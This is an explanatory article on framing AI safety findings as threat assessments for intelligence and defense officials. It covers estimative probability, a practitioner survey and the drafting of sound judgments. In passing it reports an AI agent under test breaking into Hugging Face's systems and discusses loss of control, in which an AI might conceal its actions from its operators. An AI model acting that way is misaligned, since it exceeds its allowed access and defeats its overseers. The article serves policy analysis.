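# Framing AI safety findings for national security and intelligence audiences

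## What is a threat assessment, and how does it differ from a safety finding?

A safety finding is a technical result about an AI system's dangerous abilities, failures or behavior, together with the conditions under which researchers obtained it. A threat assessment is a judgment for decision-makers about who or what could cause harm, by what means, how likely the harm is and how sure the assessors are. Framing safety findings for national security audiences means turning these results into judgments that defense, intelligence and foreign-policy officials can use. Officials can mistake a result for a forecast if its conditions are left out, and they have little to act on if it comes without an adversary, date or likelihood.

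### Where safety findings come from

Many safety findings come from capability tests, in which testers give a model a task, such as finding a software flaw or planning a laboratory procedure, and count how often it succeeds. The models of most interest are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In a red-team test, people or other AI systems are authorized to attack a model to find weaknesses, such as a way around its refusals. Incident reports describe something a system did outside any test, so the people writing them often have to reconstruct the conditions afterward.

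In an invented example, a model with its safeguards off and a standard set of hacking tools took over a simulated company network in 6 of 20 attempts. This finding is limited to the conditions tested. Ordinary users may never get the model with its safeguards off, the simulated network may have had no defenders watching it, and the success rate might be zero on a better-protected network. An official will also want to know who would use such a model, against whom and how soon, and repeating the test would not help answer those questions.

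### The parts of a threat assessment

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, publishes the best-known public example of a threat assessment, the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). The document concentrates on the coming year, and its foreword describes the job of intelligence as supplying "early warnings and indicators of changes to adversary intent and capabilities."

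One judgment in it, about Iran, contains most of the parts. Before Operation Epic Fury, the US military operation against Iran, the country had space-launch vehicles that it could use to develop a viable intercontinental missile by 2035 if its government decided to. Iran is the actor, the launch vehicles are evidence of capability, and the last clause leaves intent open. The date gives the warning time, the interval between the first signs of a danger and the harm.

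The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) defines most of these parts in its *Risk Lexicon*. An adversary is a person, group or government that carries out harmful activities or intends to. Intent is the desire or design to make a certain type of attack, and capability is the ability to make it by a particular method. DHS calls an adversary a threat only when it has both. The lexicon has no entry for opportunity. Its nearest term is vulnerability, a feature that leaves a target open to exploitation. Consequence is the effect of the event, which analysts usually measure in lives, money, damage to an organization's mission and psychological harm.

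Likelihood takes a little arithmetic. For deliberate attacks, DHS describes the usual practice of splitting it into two quantities:

$$P(\text{successful attack}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

A capability test mainly helps estimate the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. Suppose a model raises a criminal group's chance of success from 5% to 30%. If the chance that the group tries in a given year is one in ten, the yearly chance of a successful attack rises from 0.5% to 3%. If the chance of an attempt is one in a thousand, it rises from 0.005% to 0.03%. The test result is the same in both cases, but a sensible official might respond to the first and ignore the second. Estimating the chance of an attempt requires knowledge of the group.

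The two factors also affect each other. DHS notes that the probability of an event involving human will may depend on its consequences. Likewise, an attack that has become cheap and likely to succeed may attract people who would not otherwise have tried, so a more capable model could raise both factors. Testing the model cannot determine how much it raises the chance of an attempt, because that depends on how people respond.

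### Hazards, threats and loss of control

A threat usually has someone behind it, whereas a hazard, such as a flood or a badly maintained storage tank, can cause harm without an enemy. The US Department of Homeland Security's lexicon distinguishes a threat from a hazard in that a threat is directed at something. Official usage is looser, though, and the lexicon's formal definition of a threat also includes natural events. Closer to how security officials tend to think is the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition, reproduced in an online glossary by the German research organization Fraunhofer, of a threat as a person or group with the motivation, intention and capability to commit a malicious act.

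The distinction changes how governments estimate risk. For Britain's national register of serious risks, the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* sets out two procedures. For accidents and severe weather, departments use data, modeling and expert analysis to estimate the likelihood of a reasonable worst case over five years. For terrorism and cyberattacks, the period is two years, and assessors weigh attackers' aims and capabilities. The distinction matters less when planning for the aftermath. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the country prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services, whatever the cause.

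Misuse of AI fits easily into the form of a threat assessment. Its extreme case is weaponization, in which people deliberately use an AI system to cause large-scale harm. The actor is a state, a criminal group or a lone attacker, often one that an agency already watches. The analyst can record a finding that a model helps with some step of an attack under capability, and complete the rest of the assessment with familiar methods.

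Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. This can happen without anyone wanting it, so there may be no group to infiltrate or plan to intercept, and whether the system itself can be said to have intent is disputed. An analyst could classify the problem as what DHS calls an accidental hazard, which is harm from "negligence, error, or unintended failure." That category fits the origin reasonably well. But DHS also separates adaptive risks, in which people change their behavior in response to countermeasures, from non-adaptive ones such as natural and technological hazards, which do not respond. An AI system that worked against its operators might well respond, for example by concealing what it was doing. The 2010 DHS categories have no place for a risk that starts as an accident and then adapts as an adversary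 would.

The methods for assessing hazards don't solve the analyst's problem either. They work best with a record of past events, and there is no record of catastrophes from which to calculate how often an AI system escapes control. DHS acknowledges that it is generally impossible to make precise estimates of new or rare events from frequencies. That leaves subjective probability, which is an expert's degree of belief given the evidence, and experts on this subject disagree widely.

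Official texts show how hard it is to fit AI safety concerns into a threat assessment. In an annual threat update in October 2025, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, described AI systems that may evade human control as a "potential future" risk. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the UK's upper chamber, calls both the likelihood and the impact uncertain. ODNI's 2026 assessment calls it essential that humans keep control of the machines and mentions a need to mitigate the "risk of AI autonomy." Those passages contain no actor and no probability term, though the document has plenty of both in its passages on missiles and smuggling.

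This affects who takes up the problem, but not how large the danger is. It also tempts writers to add an enemy that the finding lacks. It may tempt them toward securitization too, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures.

### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence agencies express probability in estimative language, a set of fixed words that each stand for a range of probabilities. The classic argument for choosing these words carefully is Sherman Kent's CIA essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. Kent, who worked on US national estimates in the early Cold War, writes that an analyst must decide how likely an attack is and then find words that convey exactly that judgment to the reader.

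The current US rule is Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
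| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The directive strongly discourages mixing the two sets, and an analyst who mixes them must add a note that the paired terms mean the same thing. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains the British equivalent, a Probability Yardstick. It also has seven ranges but with different boundaries, so "unlikely" means roughly 25–35% in the UK and 20–45% in the US.

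It would be wrong to call a successful attack "unlikely" just because the invented model above succeeded in 30% of its attempts, even though 30% falls in that band. The test measured success given an attempt, on one simulated network, while the analyst's word has to cover the chance that someone attempts an attack in the real world and succeeds.

Confidence is separate from likelihood. It describes how well a judgment is supported, based on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a roughly even chance of landing heads. The same analyst might give even odds that a secretive laboratory has already trained a certain model, but only because there is little evidence either way. One new report could move the second estimate to 90%, while the first would change only if the coin turned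 out to be biased. A reader who sees only "roughly even chance" cannot tell these cases apart, and may commit money based on a judgment that could soon change.

Directive 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because a statement such as "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" leaves many readers unsure whether the confidence or the likelihood is high. The analyst should state the likelihood, then give the confidence level and the reasons for it separately.

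The October 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, which preceded the invasion and turned out to be badly wrong, used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether intelligence products express uncertainty properly, and the first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007.

Several of the directive's other requirements matter to anyone presenting a safety finding to intelligence analysts. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources and methods, and separate evidence from assumptions. Where appropriate, they should name indicators that would change a judgment. They should consider alternative explanations, particularly when an improbable event could have a very large impact, and they must not avoid a difficult judgment for fear of being wrong. They also must not shape an assessment to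 advocate a policy. This last requirement can be awkward for safety researchers, some of whom publish a result and recommend a law in the same document.

A practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments reports in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework, and calls it restrictive and cumbersome. The practitioner says analysts write "likely" and "unlikely" all the time, but without percentages in mind. This is one person's experience, but it is a reason to ask what an author meant by "likely" before assuming it means 55–80%.

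### Who reads the assessments, and under what rules

ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) names the President, the Cabinet, policymakers and service members as the assessment's audience. Such readers can respond to a warning in very different ways. A defense ministry buys equipment, plans operations and deploys forces, so it cares about long lead times. It can build a program on a judgment such as the projection that the number of missiles able to reach the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. Intelligence agencies read assessments as well as write them, and they can direct sources toward a gap in what they know. A foreign ministry can negotiate, but only if it has a counterpart. After the US and Chinese presidents met in October 2025, for example, Beijing agreed to halt the flow to North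 America of chemicals used to make fentanyl.

Legislative committees hold hearings, write laws and control funding. Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard presented the 2026 assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). Two months later, a bill from the committee proposed to authorize intelligence funding, change the duties of particular offices and legislate on analytic standards (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2026). The Senate also confirms the heads of several agencies, including the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

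Presidents can act faster by issuing executive orders. In June 2026, President Trump signed one on AI and cybersecurity, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that it asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The order states that its provisions on models do not create a mandatory licensing scheme, and it directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

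Many of these readers also see classified information, which a government restricts by law or order to approved people. The basic US rules are in Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). It sets three levels according to the harm that officials could reasonably expect from disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. To see such material, a person needs a favorable decision on eligibility (a clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need for that specific information to do an authorized government task (a need to know), so a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret file. Officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, and they may not classify basic scientific research with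 no clear relation to national security. Nuclear weapons data come under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act. A company that tests its own model independently can normally publish the result, but an agency that commissions the same test may be able to classify it, which limits who can check the work.

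## What do national security officials already think about AI risk?

Officials who receive a safety finding usually already have opinions about AI. The most detailed public evidence of those opinions is a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US nonprofit think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports how 111 American practitioners answered about 70 questions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded the work. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, advised on the questions and supplied two of the four authors.

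IST collected answers from April 30 to July 15, 2026, starting shortly after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model able to find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Collection ended six days before OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the results don't reflect reactions to that disclosure.

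### Who answered

IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others and offered $150 to anyone who finished. Most people filled in an online form, and 16 answered in an interview. Of the 111 respondents, 87% work or have worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Among those with government experience, 47% had served in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department, 33% in the Executive Office of the President and 21% in an intelligence agency. The group includes former under secretaries and retired generals. Because the 87% includes both current and former officials, it is unclear from that figure how many respondents could still act on a warning.

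These respondents are not typical officials. More than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 55% gave technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise, compared with 16% for intelligence. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their recruitment probably overrepresents people who consider AI important and are interested in its risks. They also note that every respondent was American, that the answer options always came in the same order, which may have favored the early ones, and that people interviewed may have given more socially acceptable answers. The retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, are less careful in their foreword, where they present the sample size as a protection against bias. A bigger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for whom IST invited or who chose to reply. An official who has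 never worked on AI may be less worried than these respondents, or may have no view at all.

### Threats and dates

When respondents ranked their top three AI threats to US national security, misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, was the most common choice at 72%. This is unsurprising because misuse fits the usual form of a threat assessment. Automated disinformation came second at 51%. Security flaws in AI systems tied at 39% with humans gradually ceding agency to AI, which is close to what safety researchers mean by loss of control.

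The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Respondents' median best guess for its arrival was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. For superintelligence, which would significantly surpass humans in every domain, the median was 2038, though twenty respondents said it would never arrive.

Each respondent also gave the dates by which they saw a 10% and a 90% chance of AGI. The median 90% date was 2040, according to *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). Seventeen people gave dates in an impossible order, such as a 90% date before the 50% one, so IST kept only their 50% dates. Errors by a sizable minority in a profession that relies on probability judgments are a reason not to assume that officials will read a forecast as its author meant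 it.

Respondents were evenly divided on whether reliable warning signs would appear before AGI, with 39% confident and 39% skeptical. Intelligence agencies exist partly to spot such signs, so a finding that includes an observable indicator may be more useful to them than another estimate of when AGI will arrive.

### Loss of control, and some misreported numbers

The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with clusters toward both ends, so few respondents gave an answer near the median. About 87% put the chance at 10% or higher.

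IST's press release turned the median estimate of 33% into a different claim, that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years." A median of 33% means that about half the respondents gave a higher number and half a lower one, which doesn't show what share of them expect the event. A 33% chance is "unlikely" on the US intelligence community's own scale, but *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), a newsletter compiled from the launch event, quotes IST's lead author, Tkeshelashvili, as saying that respondents are "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years.

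The two documents also describe the event differently. The full report refers to AI operating outside human control, and the press release adds that there would be "no way to regain it." An AI agent that escaped a test environment for an afternoon might fit the first description but not the second.

Their answers about catastrophe suggest that many respondents did not have the worst case in mind. Asked about an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, 40% gave a probability of at least 5%, and 26% gave at least 10%. Most gave lower figures, typically from 1% to just under 5%, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. A respondent could consistently put loss of control at 33% and catastrophe at 3% if they thought operators would contain most failures or that most failures would do limited damage. Researchers briefing this audience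 would do well to specify which kind of loss of control a finding concerns.

The biological weapons result was also misreported. Only 25 people, mostly specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, answered that part of the survey, so each person accounts for four percentage points. Of these, 33% said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of bioweapons development, and another 37% said that it will within two to three years. At the launch, an adviser from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave the figures as 70% for "already" and 33% for two to three years, which add up to more than 100%. Mauro printed the remark uncorrected. An official who hears that 70% of specialists think the danger is already present has a much stronger reason to act this year than one who hears that a third do.

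Those specialists also disagreed about what the danger is. Many insisted that designing a pathogen is the easy part, and that growing, storing and spreading it are still the real obstacles. A test showing that a model can help with design would probably do little to change their minds.

The press release also says that 93% of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions favored "mandatory regulations." The full report says that they favored some form of standard. Of the 42, 36% wanted federal baselines combined with rules for each sector, 31% wanted sector-specific standards, and 26% wanted mandatory federal requirements across sectors.

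### How much risk is AI leadership worth?

IST's headline result is that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. IST got this figure by comparing each person's answers to two questions. It asked how likely they thought the catastrophe described above was, and what level of catastrophic risk would be tolerable in exchange for the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. Respondents answered both by choosing a range.

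On the second question, 35% set the limit below 1%, while 26% set it at 5% or higher, including 12% who would accept a risk of 20% or more. Another 24% said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions. Their estimate of the risk was in a higher range than their limit in 45% of cases, in the same range in 16% and in a lower range in 39%. The 61% combines the first two groups, which total 34 people, or 31% of everyone surveyed. The 25 people whose estimate was clearly above their limit make up 23% of everyone surveyed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say in their executive summary that the 61% covers only people who gave concrete answers to both questions, but the foreword refers to "a majority of respondents" and the press release to a majority of "national security experts."

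Respondents who chose the same range for both questions are hard to classify. Someone who chose 1% to 5% for both might estimate the risk at 2% and accept up to 4%. The classification also depends on how respondents understood the limit. In the main text, the limit is the most risk society should accept, but in a chart caption it is the risk at which pursuing leadership would be unacceptable. Under the second definition, matching answers are a clearer sign of alarm.

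The result also doesn't show that respondents want the United States to stop pursuing leadership. On a separate question about development speed and safety, 38% chose "balanced," 32% preferred safety (12% strongly), and 29% preferred speed (2% strongly). IST describes this as a slight skew toward caution, which is fair if the emphasis is on "slight," since the three-point gap between safety and speed amounts to three or four people. Most of the strong preferences, though, were for safety.

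Fifty-four percent of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 61% supported arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. Yet international coordination came last among the measures they rated for preventing catastrophe. Respondents may think the risk is too high and that slowing down alone would not reduce it.

### What respondents say the government lacks

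Asked to choose from a list of gaps in defenses against AI threats, 59% of respondents picked speed of response, 48% legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38% coordination between government and industry. In open-ended answers, many wrote about expertise, describing a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials" and a policy community "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality." Several thought this made officials dependent on the companies whose products they were supposed to judge, and gave those companies a chance to shape policy in their own interest.

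Respondents also complained that the government cannot check company claims for itself. They pointed to years of underinvestment in testing, a lack of independent evaluation and no reliable way to measure what frontier models can do. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, highlighted this as one of the key findings. The problem applies to alarming claims as well as reassuring ones. If a company announces that its model is dangerous, an official without a testing team has to decide whether to believe it, and may suspect marketing.

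These comments are opinions about colleagues, and IST mostly did not count how many people made each one. IST staff used language models to help find themes and then read the answers themselves. IST asked people how familiar they were with AI concepts but did not test their technical knowledge. Respondents also disagreed about whether officials overestimate or underestimate AI. Most of those who addressed the pace of AI thought that officials underestimate it, but one wrote that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and underestimate how hard it is to build into military equipment.

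They agreed more on the remedy. They rated testing and evaluation higher than any other measure against catastrophic risk. The share who gave it four or five out of five for effectiveness is 74% in the detailed results but 79% in the chapter's summary. This audience seems likely to welcome a safety finding that includes its test conditions and confirmation from an outside team.

### Does the framing change support?

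There appears to be no published experiment on whether security or competition framing changes national security officials' support for AI safety measures. One obstacle is recruiting them. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said at IST's launch event that her organization had found this group very difficult to reach. Another obstacle is that small samples can reliably detect only large effects. If IST had given a random half of its 111 respondents a security-framed version of a proposal, the framing would have had to change support by about 25 percentage points for IST to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

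The closest experiment on policymakers involved state legislators. Schiff and Schiff (2024) worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 of them in late 2021 (*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*). Each legislator was randomly assigned to receive a story, expert information or basic background on the think tank. The emails also randomly emphasized either technological competition or ethics. One competition story was about the rivalry between the United States and China, and one ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

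Schiff and Schiff measured whether recipients clicked on links or signed up for and attended a webinar. Compared with the background email, expert information raised this engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, according to the abstract of their journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023). The competition and ethics versions did equally well, whatever the legislator's party. This is decent evidence that policymakers pay attention to AI even when no one mentions China. But a legislator may open a link about a proposal and then vote against it. The experiment also took place before ChatGPT was released, and state legislators do not work from intelligence assessments.

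GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) tests competition framing more directly, on the American public. Everyone first read that analysts believed a US-China AI arms race was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The others read one of three short articles: a call to invest heavily to stay ahead of China, a warning quoting Elon Musk that the race could raise the risk of catastrophic war, or the same warning with a quote from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people. Everyone then rated their agreement with two statements. One supported more investment in military AI even if it risked worsening the race, and the other supported cooperation with China even if the US lost some advantages.

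Only the Musk article had a notable effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The call to stay ahead of China had little effect, perhaps because the introduction had already made everyone think of a race. The Musk result should be treated with caution because the Hawking article gave much the same warning without the same effect. Three articles and two statements also gave six chances for an effect to appear, and one might have appeared by chance. Support for investment and support for cooperation were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so many people saw no conflict between the two.

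Opinion polls are more plentiful but weaker as evidence about framing, because the questions usually differ in several ways at once. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a group that leans toward advocacy, reports that 71% of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 supported mandatory safety testing before release, while 59% supported national security testing by the federal government. Support for safety testing was 72% in both parties, but support for national security testing was 65% among Republicans and 56% among Democrats. The security wording may not explain the lower support or the party gap, because the question also changed who would do the testing and dropped the word "mandatory."

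A rival's actions can affect opinion more than a label does. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39% of Americans supported US development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons. Support rose to 53% when the pollsters asked people to suppose that other countries had developed them first. The second question added a new premise and wasn't a randomized change of wording, but the 14-point rise suggests that a claim about a competitor could shift opinion on the same weapons.

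Polls on AI competition with China give different results depending on whether the question includes a trade-off. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% rated the importance of US leadership at six or more out of ten, but the question included no trade-off. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of voters polled in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the lead might pass to China. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar preference using a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. On average, respondents in seven countries favored safety over innovation and international over national rules.

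Evidence of an actual incident may be more persuasive than any of these frames. In August 2026 the messaging firm Engagious tested arguments for AI regulation in focus groups (*AI message testing August 2026*, 2026). The first script relied on warnings from Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which participants treated as conjecture. The second replaced those warnings with a plain account of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had not heard of, and the firm saw a "sizable persuasive effect." Engagious did not assign the scripts at random, and focus groups are small. National security officials are also more likely than the public to have heard of the incident, so the account might surprise them less.

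## How does a test result become a threat assessment?

A test result lacks the target, date and outcome of an incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face, so an analyst has to find them elsewhere to turn the result into a threat assessment. Mistakes usually come from adding details without evidence or leaving out a condition of the test.

In an invented example, a laboratory gives an unreleased AI model ten intrusion tasks on a simulated company network with no defenders, and the model completes six. All other figures about this model are also invented.

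### From 6 out of 10 to a judgment

The analyst first records which version of the model the laboratory tested, its tools and safeguards, the number of attempts allowed at each task and the state of the network. In this case, the testers switched off the safeguards and allowed one attempt per task. Ten tasks is a small sample. Even if the testers had picked them at random from all the intrusion tasks that matter, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 31% to 83%.

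The phrase "no defenders" is easy to leave out of a summary, but it may matter more than the score. Suppose a real intrusion takes four steps, and each attempt at a step has a 60% chance of success. If defenders lock the intruder out after one failure, the chance of completing all four steps is $0.6^4$, or about 13%. If nobody is watching and the model can try each step up to three times, the chance is $(1-0.4^3)^4$, or about 77%. Both figures assume that attempts are independent, but the model may always complete six of the tasks and never the other four, in which case extra attempts won't help. The analyst should therefore ask for the results of repeated runs on each task as well as the total score.

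To judge who might use the ability, the analyst has to look at past attacks, criminal forums or intelligence on a state's hacking units. The word "adversaries" is too vague, because a ransomware gang and a foreign intelligence service want different things from a model. Naming a country will get more attention, but if no evidence connects that country to this kind of model, the analyst has made up the most important part of the assessment.

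An analyst needs to know what each group of attackers can already do without AI. Suppose a test with the model records six successes in ten tasks, while experienced intruders complete seven unaided and novices complete one. The model then gives novices a large advantage but adds little to the experts' success rate. Without this comparison, a reader will credit the AI with all six successes. Comparing success rates can also understate the change, because an expert who could already break into one network might use the model to attack a hundred at once.

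Whether and when an attacker could get the model needs a separate estimate, because the developer hasn't released it. A criminal group could steal it, bypass the safeguards on a version released later, or wait until someone publishes a similar model for download, and each route has a different likely date. Summaries often omit the delay between a model being built and an attacker getting it. They may also leave out defenders, who could get the same model earlier and use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

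The consequences described in a threat assessment should match the kind of network tested. An unmonitored company network resembles those of many small firms, clinics and local governments, where an intruder could lock up records and stop services for days. An analyst can infer very little about a power grid from such a test, but could easily overstate the result by adding the phrase "critical infrastructure".

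The analyst can choose a likelihood only at this point, and it has to cover both the chance of an attempt and the chance of success. The analyst then chooses a level of confidence, which should not be high if the laboratory data are excellent but there are almost no data about the attackers.

The assessment should also name evidence that would change the judgment. For example, success against a monitored network would raise concern, and a failed attempt to repeat the result would lower it. Otherwise, officials may keep citing the assessment long after the model or the defenses have changed.

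The last step is to connect the judgment to a decision that someone has to make. The decision affects how much evidence is enough. Weak evidence may justify recommending faster software updates, because they are worthwhile even if the forecast turns out wrong. Stopping a model's release is costly, so it needs a stronger case. US analysts are not allowed to advocate a policy, but they can say which choice their judgment affects and by when.

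### A misleading version and a sound one

Here is a misleading assessment of the invented result:

> AI can now break into 60% of corporate networks without human help. Hostile states are likely to use it to shut down critical infrastructure within months.

A sound one is longer:

> Criminal groups that already attack small organizations are likely to use an AI model to hold at least one unmonitored clinic or local government to ransom within 12 months. In a laboratory test, an unreleased model with its safeguards off completed 6 of 10 intrusion tasks on one simulated network with no defenders, while novices without it completed 1. Our confidence is moderate. We have good evidence that these groups want AI tools, but we assume that a similar model can be downloaded within six months, and nobody has repeated the test. We would add larger organizations to the likely victims if the model succeeded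 against a monitored network, and lower the estimate if a repeat of the test failed. This judgment affects whether to bring forward the free monitoring service for clinics, which starts in 18 months.

The misleading version misreports 60% of tasks as 60% of networks, although the laboratory used only one network. It also omits that the test had no defenders, and "can now" implies that attackers have the model, which they don't. "Without human help" may also be wrong, since people chose the target and set up the tools.

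Its second sentence has hardly any connection to the test, because the writer had no evidence about hostile states and no test on infrastructure. "Likely" may have come from the 60%, which happens to fall in the US band for that word. In the sound version, the same word applies to a specific event, and the analyst would have to defend it with evidence about criminal groups. Unlike the 12-month forecast, "within months" has no end date, so nobody could show that it was wrong. The 12-month forecast also depends on an assumption that the reader can see and check.

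A busy official may not read all six sentences. An editor with room for two could keep the judgment about criminal groups and the sentence explaining the moderate confidence. The word "unmonitored" would still convey the most important condition of the test.

### How three official documents handle AI

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a formal assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, in May 2025. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published the intelligence community's annual assessment in March 2026. On June 22, 2026, the heads of the cyber agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a three-page statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*.

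| | NCSC | ODNI (AI section) | Five Eyes cyber security agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability terms | On most judgments | None | None |
| Confidence levels | None | None | None |
| Time frame | To 2027 | Mainly the next year | "Months" |
| Evidence shown | Types of source only | A general reference to AI in recent conflicts | None |
| Advice | Update systems and follow linked guidance | Keep humans in control of AI | Five actions for executives |

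The British assessment comes closest to the steps above. NCSC divides attackers by what they can do. It expects that only highly capable states will be able to use AI fully in advanced operations, most other groups will adapt commercial or freely available models, and novices will improve "from a low base." It also compares AI with what attackers already do, and judges that to 2027 AI will mostly improve existing methods rather than create new ones. For example, the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

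Five of the six key judgments contain "almost certainly," but several of them claim so little that they could hardly be false. One is that AI will keep making parts of cyber intrusion more effective, leading to more frequent and intense threats, which would fit either a 5% rise in attacks or a fivefold one. Another is that insufficient security will give attackers more opportunity, which is close to true by definition. Readers can easily confuse high probability with serious harm, and an official skimming for "almost certainly" would find the least informative judgments first.

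NCSC took more of a risk in judging that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" by 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. An AI agent's break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 is a good reason to revisit that judgment, but it doesn't show that the judgment was wrong at the time. Unlikely events sometimes happen, and it is debatable whether a test that went astray counts as an advanced attack. In its assessment, NCSC didn't define "advanced attack" or list evidence that would change the estimate, though it did warn that technical surprise is likely.

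If defenses lag or stay the same, there is a "realistic possibility," or roughly a 40% to 50% chance on the British scale, that critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. A journalist or minister who repeats the probability without the assumption about defenses presents a conditional warning as a forecast.

ODNI writes that state and for-profit hackers "almost certainly" will continue their attacks, but in its AI section it writes only that AI has the "potential" to aid weapons design and influence cyber operations. Its sections on cyber threats and weapons of mass destruction don't mention AI. Readers therefore get no estimate of how much AI changes the threat from ransomware.

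At the Senate hearing on the assessment, Gabbard did give an example, a data-extortion operation in August 2025 in which attackers used an AI tool against hospitals, emergency services and other targets. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) covers the hearing and finds AI far more prominent than in the 2024 and 2025 assessments, mostly as something that affects every other threat. It also notes that disinformation and election interference, major topics in 2024, had almost disappeared. There was still evidence of those uses of AI, so their near-absence may reflect political priorities more than a change in the threat. The assessment covers information only up to March 14, before Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos that spring, and an annual document cannot easily keep up with models that change every few months.

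The statement by the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, written for company boards, is more a call to action than an assessment. They expect frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defense, and they write, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They don't specify which expectations they mean, who holds them or what will have happened by then. Near the end they make a different and more defensible point, that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months.

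The agencies recommend five actions: reduce the number of exposed systems, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten access controls, and prepare for incidents. They concede that none of this is new. That makes the lack of published evidence less serious, because a company would benefit from these steps even if the timeline were wrong. The same statement would be poor support for restricting a model or granting emergency powers. Readers also cannot tell from it whether Britain's agency, which signed it, still thought fully automated attacks were unlikely.

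The warning grew stronger as others repeated it. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) introduced it by referring to AI finding and exploiting flaws "at unprecedented speed and scale," a phrase that does not appear in the joint text. On the day of publication, NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) said that AI might be able to "breach and overwhelm" the defenses of governments and businesses worldwide in months. NTD also credited the statement to the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, which did not sign it. The original gave no probability and defined no event, so a reporter had little to check the stronger version against.

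### Loss of control, where there is no foreign actor

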